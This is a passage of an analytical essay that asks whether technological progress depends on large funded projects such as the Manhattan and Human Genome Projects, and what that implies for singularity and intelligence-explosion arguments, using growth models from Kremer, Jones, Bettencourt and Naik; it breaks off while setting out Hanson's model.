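# Technological buy-in models: does progress depend on large funded projects?

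## What the buy-in model claims

A buy-in model of technology is the view that technology advances only, or mainly, when people make a large, deliberate investment in a project. On this view, a technology advances quickly when a government or other funder invests in it, and slows or stops when the funding ends. The usual examples are the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, and the Human Genome Project, the international programme that sequenced human DNA. "Buy-in model" is not a standard term.

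The buy-in model matters mainly because it seems to rule out a technological singularity, which a number of writers expect. A singularity here means growth in technology that feeds on itself and keeps speeding up. If every advance needs a new payment, the argument goes, one advance does not bring about the next, so growth does not feed on itself. The argument also needs the premise that an advance does not itself make the next payment larger, easier to afford or more likely.

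### Strong and weak buy-in

Strong buy-in is the claim that no significant progress happens without a large project. Weak buy-in is the claim that progress continues without one, but that large projects cause most of the big advances.

A single technology that improved a great deal without a large project would refute strong buy-in. Weak buy-in could survive many such cases, as long as they made up less than half of the total. Testing it requires counting big advances and judging which ones a project caused and which would have happened anyway. Given the second premise above, strong buy-in also rules out runaway growth. Weak buy-in allows it, because progress between projects might compound by itself, and large projects would then only speed up growth that was going to run away anyway.

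Both versions need a definition of "large project" that does not depend on how the project turned out. If the total spending of several hundred competing firms over forty years counts as one project, strong buy-in is true of nearly every modern technology, but only trivially, because hardly anything improves without spending. The interesting claim is about concentrated effort, meaning a single programme with a stated goal and a budget that somebody could have refused.

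### The runaway view

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for runaway growth in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky quotes the passage in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) and notes that many people have since questioned this conclusion.

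Good's story begins with a purchase. He thought it would be uneconomical to build a machine with only ordinary human abilities, but fairly probable that twice the money would buy ultraintelligence. He weighed that price against an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world. In an earlier essay, Good (1962) had imagined paying for a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby Newton, educating it, and then asking it to design a larger and far more economical one. A believer in buy-in can accept everything before that last step. The dispute is over whether the second machine would require another investment of the same size.

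Ray Kurzweil (2001) argues in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that technological progress has always accelerated, even without an ultraintelligent machine, because people use the tools from one stage of technology to build the next. He estimated that the rate of progress doubles roughly every decade, which would fit about 20,000 years of progress, at the 2001 pace, into the twenty-first century. His main evidence was a plot of 49 calculators and computers, in which speed per unit of cost doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), Kurzweil has since claimed that the trend makes a singularity inevitable, and he dates it to 2045. The claim of inevitability is the hardest to reconcile with the buy-in model, because a funder can always decline to fund a project.

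Kurzweil also gives funding a role. He argues that people put more resources into a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, and he counts this as another positive feedback. In his mathematical model of computing, the growth of knowledge alone produces exponential growth at a constant rate, and the rate starts to rise when he adds exponentially growing spending. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether success attracts money, as Kurzweil argues, or money comes for outside reasons, such as a war, and leads to success. If success attracts money reliably enough, the feedback continues through the funders even though progress depends on funding.

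Good's thesis and Kurzweil's both involve self-reinforcing technological progress, but Yudkowsky distinguished them in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Kurzweil's stronger claim is that change follows smooth, predictable curves, whereas the intelligence explosion Good described would break those curves once machines did the designing. A long stall in some field of engineering would therefore be evidence against Kurzweil's thesis but hardly against Good's, because Good's mechanism cannot start until machines can do research.

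Yudkowsky illustrates the stakes with the first nuclear reactor, though he disclaims any argument by analogy. In a reactor, *k* is the average number of neutrons that one neutron produces through fission. As Enrico Fermi's team withdrew the control rod in steps of six inches, the neutron level rose each time and then flattened out. After one further pull *k* passed 1, and the level kept doubling every two minutes until they shut the reactor down. In these terms, strong buy-in is the claim that technology has *k* below 1, so each push gives a rise and then a plateau. Yudkowsky calls the possible returns when an AI reinvests in its own intelligence "fizzle" (below 1), "combustion" (slightly above) and "explosion" (far above). Toby Ord allows for a similar spread in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, where self-improvement may explode, merely multiply the speed of progress,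 or peter out. The reactor also suggests caution in arguing from history, because the neutron level flattened out after each pull until *k* passed 1, and the earlier plateaus would not have shown that the next pull was safe.

### Which singularities the model excludes

The buy-in model is relevant to only some meanings of "singularity". Anders Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* collects nine meanings from the literature. The last column below is inferred from the definition of strong buy-in and is not part of his survey.

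| Meaning in Sandberg's list | Content | Relation to strong buy-in |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster | Conflicts, unless funding grows to match |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds the development of the next | Conflicts |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems make themselves smarter still | Conflicts, as long as people must fund each round |
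| Emergence of superintelligence | Something smarter than humans appears | Compatible |
| Prediction horizon | The future becomes impossible to foresee | Compatible |
| Phase transition | Society or life shifts to a new form of organisation | Compatible |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises payoffs and instability until a crisis | Conflicts only if the payoffs sustain growth unaided |
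| Inflexion point | Growth turns from speeding up to slowing down | Compatible |
| Infinite progress | The rate of progress becomes infinite in finite time | Conflicts, though few people hold this view |

Self-improving technology conflicts most clearly with strong buy-in, which excludes that kind of feedback. Accelerating change conflicts with it less directly, because an exponential curve does not show what caused it. A funder who doubled the budget on a schedule might get exponential progress without any feedback.

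The buy-in model does not rule out a single abrupt transition. Sandberg describes a "linear takeover" in which human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises from far below in a straight line. Observers notice little until the line crosses the narrow human range, when the change looks sudden even though progress has not accelerated. One long, well-funded programme could bring about this transition and then end. The mathematician Vernor Vinge, who popularised the term "singularity", wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that for him its essence was superhuman intellect. The dependence of progress on funding is therefore a bad argument against a singularity in Vinge's sense. The argument worth testing is that this dependence rules out runaway growth.

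Sandberg's survey contains no buy-in model, but two of its entries are close to one. Rescher's law says that the number of first-rate scientific findings grows only with the logarithm of total investment, so budgets must grow exponentially to sustain steady progress. Every advance has to be paid for, and each costs more than the last. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff built a model that includes spending on AI as an explicit term and starts when machines approach human ability. In it, cutting spending a hundredfold delays the singularity from under five years away to about twenty-one, but does not prevent it.

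### Four predictions

If strong buy-in is right, a technology should progress little before the funding, jump during it, and stall after it, and the gaps between successive jumps should not shorten. A jump is progress well above the earlier trend during a project. A stall is progress well below that trend after the funding ends, so a return to the old pace does not count. Weak buy-in also predicts the jump, but allows slower progress before and after it.

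A chart with a linear scale can make it look as if little progress came before the funding. Steady exponential growth looks flat and then steep on such a chart, and a project that happened to start near the steep part will get the credit. Kurzweil's example is the internet, which grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes over two years in the 1980s, when the public didn't notice, and from 20 million to 80 million over two years a decade later, when everybody did. Both are fourfold increases, so comparisons of progress before and after funding have to use proportional rates. Earlier progress can also be missed because it is obscure. A post by AI Impacts, a group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, proposes that lesser-known but notable advances precede many of the famous ones. Its author had not checked the pattern rigorously, but if it holds, some great projects seem to follow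 little progress partly because the earlier advances were not well publicized.

The jump should also be judged by a reasonable standard. Many research steps must happen in sequence, and Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives the example that no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. A modest, delayed jump from a huge budget is therefore weak evidence against buy-in. A jump alone also doesn't show which theory is right, since both predict fast progress inside a funded project. Kurzweil claims the Human Genome Project as support for his own theory because it finished slightly ahead of schedule, after critics had calculated that it would take thousands of years at its initial speed. In a talk that the Long Now Foundation (2005) summarised, he added that the sceptics still thought they were right in year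 ten.

The two views differ more clearly once the funding ends. Under the buy-in model, improvement should then decline. AI Impacts suggests nearly the opposite pattern, in which the first version of a new technology almost always has very little practical value and rapid improvement comes afterward. On that pattern, if a project paid for the first version and then closed, the technology would improve fastest after the closure.

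Kurzweil holds that the time between major shifts halves every decade. If jumps depend on wars and budgets, the gaps between them should show no such trend. Lists of great breakthroughs are a poor way to test this, and measured performance within one technology is a better guide. Sandberg recounts that Theodore Modis fitted an S-shaped curve to a set of evolutionary turning points and placed the present about halfway along it. Kurzweil then replotted the same data and found rapid acceleration. Robert Aunger used a different dataset and found that transitions came closer together, then plateaued over the last century. Sandberg points out that people remember recent events better and find them more dramatic, which alone would make the gaps seem to shrink.

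### Stalls that have nothing to do with money

A technology can slow down because it is running out of room. The simplest description is the logistic or S-shaped curve, which Sandberg writes for knowledge *X* with an upper limit *K* as

X′ = r(K − X)X

where X′ is the speed of growth and *r* is a constant. Dividing by *X* gives the proportional growth rate, r(K − X), which shrinks as *X* approaches the limit. When the technology has covered a tenth of the distance, the rate is 0.9rK; at nine tenths it is 0.1rK, a ninefold fall. Money appears nowhere in the equation. If a project happens to end somewhere on the upper bend, the record will show fast progress, then the end of funding, then very little, exactly as buy-in predicts, and the budget may have had no part in it.

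Progress can also slow without any ceiling. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that innovations tend to become harder to find as a field goes on. The Global Priorities Institute's summary of the paper uses chip-making as an example. If so, a constant budget would buy less progress each year.

Timing helps to tell these cases apart. If the growth rate began to fall while the budget was still rising, lost funding did not start the decline. If new money for the same approach restores the old pace, the approach had not reached a ceiling. The cases are harder to separate when funders leave because returns are falling. In Yudkowsky's "fizzle" scenario, for example, faster chips accomplish little more than the previous generation did, so Intel has too little incentive to build new factories. Progress and funding then stop together, and the date the funding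 ended does not show which declined first.

Kurzweil accepts that every particular method follows an S-curve. He counts five successive methods of computing, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits, each taking over as the one before approached its limit, so that computing overall kept growing exponentially. The buy-in model is compatible with these curves but differs from Kurzweil's account on why a new method arrives. In his account it arrives because the old one has run out, while under the buy-in model it arrives only if somebody pays for a large project to develop it.

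## When bought progress stalls and when it runs away

Growth economists have an equation that turns the dispute over buy-in into a question about a few numbers. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, credits its general form to the economist Charles Jones. With slightly different letters, it is

A′ = δ I^λ A^φ

A is the level of the technology, such as computations per dollar or crop yield per hectare, and A′ is the speed at which it improves. I is the research input in a given period, meaning money, people, equipment and computing power. δ is a positive constant that depends on the units.

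The exponent λ, which is above zero, measures how strongly progress responds to more input. At λ = 1, doubling the input doubles progress. A λ below 1 means extra researchers partly duplicate one another's work, and a λ above 1 means they make one another more productive.

The exponent φ, the knowledge feedback, measures how much existing technology helps or hinders the next advance at a given input. If φ is positive, past advances help, as when better instruments allow better experiments. If φ is zero, the same input produces the same absolute improvement each time. If φ is negative, each further step is harder because earlier researchers have already found the easy ideas.

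### What a flat budget buys

If I falls to zero, A′ is zero as well, and the technology stays where it is. This is strong buy-in in its purest form. (The equation has no term for forgetting, although real technologies can go backwards. Kremer mentions archaeological evidence that the Tasmanians lost the ability to make bone tools.)

If a funder instead pays the same amount every year, each doubling of the technology takes 2^(1−φ) times as long as the one before. The table shows the results for a technology that starts by improving at 5% a year.

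| φ | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Growth rate after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 8 times | 1.25% |
| 0 | 2 times | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 3.3% |
| 1 | the same | 5% |
| 1.5 | 0.7 times | 10%, with a blow-up in year 40 |
| 2 | half | blow-up in year 20 |

With φ below 1, research productivity (the proportional improvement per unit of research input) falls as the technology improves. Progress continues, but the growth rate falls towards zero. With φ = 1, growth is exponential. With φ above 1, A blows up in finite time, meaning that it passes every finite level before a fixed date. At φ = 2, for example, if the first doubling takes 10 years, the next ones take 5 years, 2.5 years and so on, for a total of 20 years.

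The φ = 2 case is a counterexample to the argument that progress cannot run away if someone has to pay for all of it. Progress runs away in this case even though the payments never grow. Interrupting the funding only delays this. If the funder pays for 10 years, stops for 30 and then resumes, the technology doubles in the first 10 years, stands still for 30, and then doubles again in 5. The runaway comes after 20 funded years in total, however they are spaced. To rule out a runaway, the argument also needs the premise that a flat budget does not buy faster and faster progress.

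That premise is probably true of the economy as a whole. Kremer notes that with φ above 1, the growth rate would rise faster and faster. Growth in income per head rose by about 1.5 points over the nineteenth century, from about 0.5% to 2% a year, and by no more than that over the twentieth. He concludes that φ is at most 1. Even Kurzweil, in a discussion with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec that Sandberg quotes, found an exponent above 1 hard to justify. This evidence is about broad aggregates, though, and a single technology might be an exception for a while.

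Some economists exclude φ above 1 for a weaker reason. Sandberg describes a paper that rejects any growth equation in which knowledge becomes infinite or starts from zero at a finite date, which leaves only φ = 1. He replies that a rough model of a complicated process need not hold for all time. Newton's theory of gravity also has singularities, and they mark the point where the theory stops applying. Similarly, a blow-up in a growth equation is best understood as growth that speeds up until something outside the equation intervenes.

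A funder might also raise the budget at a steady rate n, regardless of results. If φ is below 1, growth in the technology then settles at λn/(1−φ), another result that Kremer takes from Jones. With φ = −2 and λ = 1, a budget that grows by 6% a year leads to growth that settles at 2% a year rather than running away. If φ = 1, the growth rate rises along with the budget, which is how Kurzweil gets acceleration from exponentially growing spending. But the funder has to keep paying for that acceleration, because the growth rate stops rising if the budget stops growing.

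### When success brings in money

In Kurzweil's model spending grows on its own schedule. Sandberg finds it unclear why it should, and notes that if knowledge had any positive effect on those resources, the model would blow up in finite time. The simplest way to include such an effect is to let investment rise with the technology:

I = s A^η

Here s is a positive constant and η says how strongly investment responds to progress. At η = 0 funders ignore progress. At η = 1 investment rises in proportion to the technology, and at η = 2 a doubling of the technology quadruples it. Putting this into the first equation gives

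A′ = δ s^λ A^(φ + λη)

This has the same form as the flat-budget equation, with φ + λη in place of φ, so progress runs away when φ + λη exceeds 1.

If φ = −2 and λ = 1, progress gets much harder as the technology improves, and the condition becomes −2 + η > 1, or η > 3. Each doubling needs 2³ = 8 times as much input as the one before, so investment has to rise more than eightfold every time the technology doubles. If the first doubling takes 10 years, the next ones go as follows.

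| η | Rise in investment per doubling | Successive doubling times (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 10, 80, 640 |
| 1 | 2 times | 10, 40, 160 |
| 2 | 4 times | 10, 20, 40 |
| 3 | 8 times | 10, 10, 10 |
| 4 | 16 times | 10, 5, 2.5 |

An η above 3 would require demand to grow very quickly as prices fall. Suppose firms spend a fixed share of their sales revenue on research, and A is performance per dollar, so that doubling A halves the price of a given performance. Revenue then rises more than eightfold only if customers buy more than sixteen times as much at half the price. If they buy less than twice as much, revenue shrinks, η is negative, and progress leaves less money for the next round of research. Government research budgets don't depend on sales, but a legislature that multiplied its budget by eight after every doubling of A would soon run out of tax revenue.

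The constant s matters much less than η. With λ = 1, halving s doubles the time until the blow-up but does not prevent it. Progress can therefore run away even when s is small, if the budget responds strongly enough to success. If the budget does not respond at all, even a large s cannot produce a runaway as long as φ is at most 1.

The loop can close without anyone deciding to reward the technology. Sandberg describes a model in which society saves a fixed share of its output as capital, and some of that capital goes into research. Even with a fixed population, the model blows up if the exponents on technology and capital in the research equation add up to more than 1. At that threshold, capital and technology grow at the same rate, so this is the condition above with η = 1. The same condition applies to AI that improves its own software. AI researchers usually state it as r > 1, where r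 is the number of times software performance doubles when cumulative research input doubles.

### Separate projects

The buy-in model is about large, separate projects, which have the same kind of threshold as these smooth equations. The following example illustrates this with invented numbers.

Suppose that nothing improves between projects, as strong buy-in requires. Each project costs c times as much as the last, and each success multiplies the yearly budget by g. The wait for a project is its cost divided by the yearly budget, so each wait is c/g times the previous one.

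Suppose the first project costs $10 billion and the budget is $1 billion a year, so the project takes 10 years, and let c = 2. If g = 1.5, the second project costs $20 billion on a budget of $1.5 billion a year and takes 13.3 years, and the third takes 17.8. The jumps continue but get further apart. If g = 3, the first three waits are 10, 6.7 and 4.4 years, and even with infinitely many projects the waits sum to only 10/(1 − 2/3) = 30 years. Funders pay for every jump in both cases, and whether progress stalls or runs away depends only on how much the budget grows after each one.

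In the fast series, g would have to fall before the twelfth project unless the earlier projects had enlarged the economy enormously. The twelfth project's budget would be $177 trillion a year, while Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, puts world output in 2019 at $74 trillion. This limit does little to rule out rapid change, because ten jumps would already have happened in less than 30 years.

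A minimum delay between projects can also keep progress from running away. In Fermi's reactor, according to Yudkowsky, about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the further breakdown of fission products, and the reaction could not sustain itself without them. That kept the doubling time at two minutes. If the prompt neutrons alone had reached the same *k*, the reaction level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Research funding has delays too, in committees, budget years and construction. If projects must finish at least two years apart, the jumps in the fast series come every two years from the fifth project on. Growth is then steady if each jump is a similar proportional improvement.

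### Cities that need innovations on a deadline

A well-known model of cities also has jumps at shrinking intervals, but for a different reason. *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities* (Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues, 2007) used data on urban areas in the United States, China and Europe and found that many quantities follow Y = Y₀N^β, where N is a city's population. For infrastructure, such as road surface, β is about 0.8, so large cities need less per person. For wages, patents and other measures of wealth and innovation, β is about 1.2. For new patents in the United States it was 1.27, so a city twice as large produced about 2.4 times as many.

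They then assume that a city spends its resources either on maintaining the people it has, at a cost of R per person per unit of time, or on adding people, at a cost of E each. This gives

dN/dt = (Y₀/E)N^β − (R/E)N

With β below 1, upkeep eventually absorbs all resources and the population levels off. With β = 1, growth is exponential. With β above 1, a city large enough to cover its upkeep grows faster than exponentially, towards an infinite population at a finite date. Resources run out before that date, and the city stagnates and then collapses. Only a major innovation can prevent this, by resetting the terms of the equation and starting a new cycle. But the new cycle starts with a larger population N, so the next crisis comes sooner, after a time proportional to 1/N^(β−1).

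Bettencourt and colleagues estimate that time at roughly 50 years for a city of a million. With β = 1.2, it would be about 32 years for a city of ten million, so the intervals shorten by only about 13% each time the population doubles.

The city model's resemblance to a runaway in funded projects is partly superficial. The waits in the fast series above shrink because money arrives sooner, whereas the deadlines in the city model shrink because consumption rises. No term in the model's equation supplies the innovation that the city needs. If each innovation required a large project, growth would continue only as long as funders met ever shorter deadlines. Missing one would be worse than a stall, since the city would shrink. A believer in buy-in could accept all of this and add that funders will eventually fail to pay.

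The historical evidence for the cycles is thin. Bettencourt and colleagues show that New York's population went through successively shorter periods of faster-than-exponential growth, which fit the formula with β = 1.09. But this is only one city, and at that β, doubling the population shortens the interval by only 6%. The other exponents mostly come from comparing different cities at about the same time, so applying them to the cycles assumes that a single city follows the same curve as it grows. Bettencourt and colleagues also say that the cycles are consistent with waves of technological change, but they cite Kurzweil, whose dating of such waves other researchers dispute.

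### Kremer's closed loop

Kremer's model of world population since one million B.C. is the standard example of a closed loop, and it contains no funders at all. The research input is people. Output depends on technology and on the number of workers, p, on a fixed amount of land:

Y = A p^α, with α between 0 and 1

Income per head is therefore A p^(α−1), which falls as more people share the same land. Following Thomas Malthus, Kremer assumes that population rises when income per head is above a certain level and falls when it is below. Population then settles where income per head equals that level. This makes p proportional to A^(1/(1−α)), so better technology supports more people at the same income.

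More people also produce better technology. Kremer assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, and an invention costs the same to make however many people go on to use it. The growth rate of technology is therefore proportional to population, A′/A = δp. Combining the two steps gives

p′/p = δp/(1−α)

If population doubles, its growth rate doubles too. Kremer notes that this would produce an infinite population in finite time if nothing interrupted it.

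In terms of the earlier condition, population is the input I, and η is 1/(1−α). Kremer treats one third as a generous estimate of land's share of output, 1−α, which makes η equal to 3. Doubling technology then supports eight times as many people, exactly the response needed to keep progress from slowing in the example with φ = −2. In Kremer's simple version, φ and λ are both 1, so φ + λη is 4, far above the threshold.

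#### How well the loop fits the past

Kremer's main evidence is that the population grew faster when it was larger. By his figures, it grew about 0.04% a year between 10,000 B.C. and the year 1, 0.07% a year from then until 1600, and 2% a year in the 1960s. Across 37 periods, each additional billion people is associated with about half a percentage point more annual growth. The early figures are rough, but he argues that their errors are tiny in absolute terms because growth was so close to zero.

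Kremer also found something like a natural experiment. When the polar ice melted around 10,000 B.C., rising seas cut off the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island from one another. If population drives technology, the largest region should have advanced furthest by 1500, and the Old World had. The Americas came second, with cities and elaborate calendars, then Australia, then Tasmania, where people lacked even the boomerang. On Flinders Island everyone had died out. Kremer calculates that the four inhabited regions would fall in this order by chance one time in 24, or one time in 120 if Flinders Island is included.

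That is suggestive, but five places are a small sample, and larger landmasses may have other features that help invention, such as a wider choice of crops and animals. The numbers fit less well than the ranking. When Kremer set the model to match the Old World, it predicted 0.06 people per square kilometre in the Americas in 1500, compared with the historical estimate he used of 0.36.

An older objection is that China and India had huge populations for centuries without leading the world in research. Kremer answers that poverty may make people less inventive, so a country with too many people for its land does badly. In his model, though, population grows in the long run because technology improves. Income per person stays level while population rises, so total invention still rises. Institutions may explain most of the difference between countries in any one century, but the long-run trend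 can still hold.

Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, offers a rival account of the acceleration. He finds that population first grew exponentially at a constant, very low rate, then somewhat faster, and that growth became hyperbolic, the pattern that leads to a blow-up, only around 1700. He attributes this last change to the massive use of fossil fuels, and shows that atmospheric carbon dioxide rose linearly with population between 1700 and 2000. If he is right, the number of inventors contributed less to the steepest part of the curve than Kremer supposed. However, the correlation cannot settle the question, because people had to invent the engines that burned the fuel.

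On either account, the episode is a problem for strong buy-in, because farming, metalworking and the calendar improved over thousands of years without anything like a modern research programme. A defender of strong buy-in could limit the claim to modern technology, where the discoveries that need little funding may have run out, but would then have to explain when and why it began to be true.

#### How the loop broke

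The electrical engineers Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, had taken the same pattern literally, or pretended to. They fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ, and it reached infinity in late 2026, give or take five and a half years. They chose Friday 13 November as the day. They added that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years from the evidence of his own time, and Napoleon to within 30.

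According to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026), the curve's forecasts for the 1970s and 1980s were more accurate than many demographers' projections, and population did not fall below the curve until about 1993. For 2020, the formula gives about 27 billion people, more than three times the real number. Open Philanthropy reports that the population growth rate had already peaked in 1968, at 2.1% a year, and has since fallen by half.

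Kremer's fuller model explains this. Population takes time to respond to technology, so once technology advances quickly enough, births cannot keep up and income per head rises. At high incomes people have fewer children, so runaway growth weakened the link from technology to population that had sustained it.

This matters for the buy-in model because the same research process, with φ unchanged, can run away or not depending on how the input responds. Kremer estimates φ = 2/5 and λ = 6/5 by combining the long historical record with modern growth of 2% a year in productivity and 1% in population. With the population loop intact, those values put φ + λη at 4, which is explosive. If population instead grows at 1% a year, a rate set outside the model, they give steady technological growth of 2%. Jones (1999), *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, also built a growth model that matches thousands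 of years of nearly flat living standards followed by a dramatic rise within two centuries.

A richer world might have restored the feedback loop through capital and research spending. To look for this feedback, Open Philanthropy's analyst replaced population with the value of world output since 10,000 B.C. and added random shocks. In the best fit, the median blow-up date is 2047, with a 95% range of plus or minus 16 years. But growth since 1990 has been slower and steadier than the model predicts from earlier history. The fit is also less independent of Kremer's than it looks, because most people lived near subsistence before 1800, so the output estimates for that period mostly track population.

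### What the no-runaway conclusion assumes

The buy-in model rules out a runaway only if φ + λη is at most 1. This condition concerns research input in real terms, which can grow even when funding does not. If researchers use computers to design better computers, a flat budget buys twice as much computing every time performance per dollar doubles, so η is 1 for that part of the input. Evidence that funders ignore success would therefore not show that η is zero.

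For weak buy-in to hold, unfunded progress must not compound either, so anyone who believes in it needs a separate reason to think that such progress dies down by itself. In Kremer's loop, it did not die down as long as more technology meant more people.

The condition also has to hold for technologies taken together. A field whose own feedback is too weak to run away can still gain better tools or richer funders from other fields. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* argues that the same is true of whole economies, where equations linking population, capital, research and technology can explode even when none of them would alone. It extrapolates a critical date of 2052, give or take ten years, and treats this as a change in behaviour rather than a literal infinity.

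The model's predictions also depend on the exponents staying constant. The fall in birth rates shows that research input can become less responsive to technology within a few generations, and the equations allow it to become more responsive again. Kremer suggests that φ may have been unusually high around the industrial revolution because a group of related inventions came together. A long record of φ below 1 would not rule out another such period.

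Finally, the sum has to be below the threshold by a detectable margin. Take three technologies that each start out improving at 5% a year, with φ + λη equal to 0.9, 1 and 1.1. After 20 years they have improved 2.6-fold, 2.7-fold and 2.9-fold, differences that measurement error could easily hide. After a century the improvements are about 58-fold, 148-fold and 1,000-fold, and the third technology is halfway to a blow-up.

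## Why research money comes in surges and why it stops

The threshold for runaway growth depends partly on η, which describes research input as rising smoothly with success. Real research budgets are less regular. A government or an industry may spend little on a problem for decades, spend heavily for five or ten years, and then stop. Whether such surges can produce runaway growth depends on whether they come closer together, which depends on what causes them.

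### All-or-nothing projects

Some technologies, such as the atomic bomb, are useless until they are complete. In a small lump of bomb fuel, too many neutrons escape for a chain reaction to sustain itself. Above the critical mass, each fission causes more than one further fission on average (*k* exceeds 1), as happened in Fermi's reactor, and the lump can explode. Half a critical mass would not explode at all. Similarly, if the American government had stopped paying for the Manhattan Project halfway through, it would have had expensive factories but no weapon.

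Most of these costs were fixed because the project had to build whole factories before it could produce useful amounts of fuel. The Congressional Research Service (2009), in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, notes that planners were unsure how well production would work, so they built both uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and plutonium plants at Hanford, Washington. A weapon required both the fuel and the design work at Los Alamos, and the project had nothing to sell along the way. The total cost was roughly fifteen times an early estimate that covered a shorter period, so even a funder willing to pay for the whole project could not have known the price in advance.

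With a threshold like this, λ is not constant. Extra money has no visible effect on output until spending nears the threshold, when a small addition can increase output greatly. A funder therefore has reason to spend either nothing or enough to finish, which is one cause of funding surges.

The threshold applied more to the usable product than to the knowledge behind it. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split the uranium atom in Berlin in 1938, before any large project, and Fermi's team could measure the neutron level in their reactor before the reaction sustained itself in 1942. A chart of energy from man-made fission would stay near zero until that year and then rise vertically, while a chart of what physicists knew would rise much earlier. The strong buy-in model therefore looks more convincing if one counts only finished products.

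Other large projects divide quite easily. Gisler, Sornette and Woodard (2010), in *Exuberant innovation*, describe a meeting in 1986 at which the biologist Walter Gilbert estimated that sequencing the human genome would cost $3 billion, or a dollar for each chemical letter. The figure caused an uproar, and Gilbert then suggested sequencing the 1% of the genome with known functions, then another 10%, and then the rest, with equal resources for each stage. That would require the cost per letter to fall about ninetyfold between the first stage and the last. Biologists could have used the results of the first stage even if the money had then run out. When a project can be divided like this and the money still comes in a surge, the explanation must lie with the funders.

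### Buyers at the first price

Firms can also stop paying for improvements that are technically feasible. Vipul Naik explains why in *Supply, demand, and technological progress* (2014), which he wrote under contract for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute but which gives his own views. He starts with a good that costs $10 to make and research that would cut that cost to $5.

Suppose $1,000 of research would cut the cost of making a product from $10 to $5 per unit. If 30 rich enthusiasts will pay $100 each, the producer already earns $2,700, and the research would add only $150. If 300 people will pay $10 each, the producer earns nothing now and would earn $1,500 after the research. Poor customers who will pay only $1 would add nothing, however many there are, because $5 is still too much for them. So only the 300 buyers at $10 make the research worthwhile.

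A technology therefore needs successive groups of buyers, each larger and willing to pay less than the one before. In Naik's example, rich people bought mobile phones in 1994 and middle-income people bought them in 2004, which helped make phones affordable for many poor people by 2014. If one of these groups is missing, progress can stop there. A thousandfold improvement might repay its cost in theory, but the cost and uncertainty are usually too great unless the intermediate steps are profitable. Naik applies this argument to the singularity, since an impressive result thirty years away does little to attract commercial investment today.

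Steady exponential progress also requires people to keep wanting more in proportion to what they have. Naik doubts that they do. In the 1990s he filled a 270-megabyte hard disk with ordinary documents and a few games. By 2013 he had 500 gigabytes and would have paid little for more. A few friends told him they would pay between $45 and $85 for a one-terabyte flash drive. Such drives then cost $3,000, and $85 bought about an eighth of a terabyte.

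Naik's own disks and a poll of his friends are weak evidence about the world market. A commenter objected that people who don't want larger disks at home may still want cheap storage online. Naik replied that online copies would at most roughly quadruple the demand for space, and might reduce it, because services can share one copy of a song among many customers. But the general argument requires only that some technologies, not necessarily disks, become good enough for most buyers before they reach their physical limits.

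When demand fails in this way, the technology stalls but does not usually go backwards. Knowledge is cheap to store, so production costs stay low even if sales fall. Progress can also resume. For example, faster processors might allow new programs that fill large disks, and people would then pay for better disks again. Naik accepts this, but points out that continued exponential growth would then need several technologies to advance together, and a delay in any one could hold up the others.

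This produces jumps and stalls even without a large project. When progress stalls after a project ends, it may therefore be hard to tell whether the cause is the funder leaving, the lack of a market for the next improvement, or both.

Firms choose investments based on the demand they expect, which may never appear. Naik says that investors in the technology bubble of 1998–2001 paid for internet infrastructure on false premises and permanently lowered its price. But he largely discounts this benefit because the same resources might have produced something more valuable elsewhere.

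### Money that moves to another field

A commenter on Naik's post raised the more serious objection that people who stop spending on better disks will spend the money on something else, which encourages progress there. As long as society grows richer and keeps investing a fixed percentage in science and technology, total progress continues, and the neglected field eventually benefits from better tools and larger budgets.

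The commenter illustrated this with a temporary cut. Suppose that the resources available for research double every ten years, and that society halves computing's share for one decade and then restores it. If progress depends on cumulative spending, a level of computing that was due in thirty years arrives only about a year late, because the lost spending came when budgets were smallest. (The commenter's own figures for the delay were between one and two years.)

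Naik agreed that the economy would probably keep growing exponentially for some time, though perhaps at a different rate. His argument was only about the particular technologies whose continued growth people use as evidence that a singularity is near. He added that the economy should grow faster if money leaves computing because something better has come along, but growth could slow if money leaves because people are broadly satisfied and the easy discoveries have been made. He thought a stall followed by a recovery was plausible, but did not expect it to produce runaway progress.

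The commenter's point is a good argument against inferring the end of progress from the end of one programme. It is weaker evidence that progress accelerates. If output rises in proportion to technology, investing a fixed share of output gives η = 1, and whether progress runs away still depends on λ and φ. Moving money between fields makes a runaway more likely only if the new field has higher values of these parameters.

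### Hanson's slow and fast modes

In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) asks how much investment an economy will supply as technology improves. He counts as capital anything that helps produce what people want, including skills and research results. Some capital makes consumer goods and the rest makes more capital.

His model has three parts, given here in different letters and with his standard value for people's aversion to risk.

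1. Investors require a return of ρ + g. Here ρ is the rate at which they discount the future, about 3% a year, and g is the growth of consumption per head. They ask for more when g is high because people who expect to be richer are less willing to give something up now.
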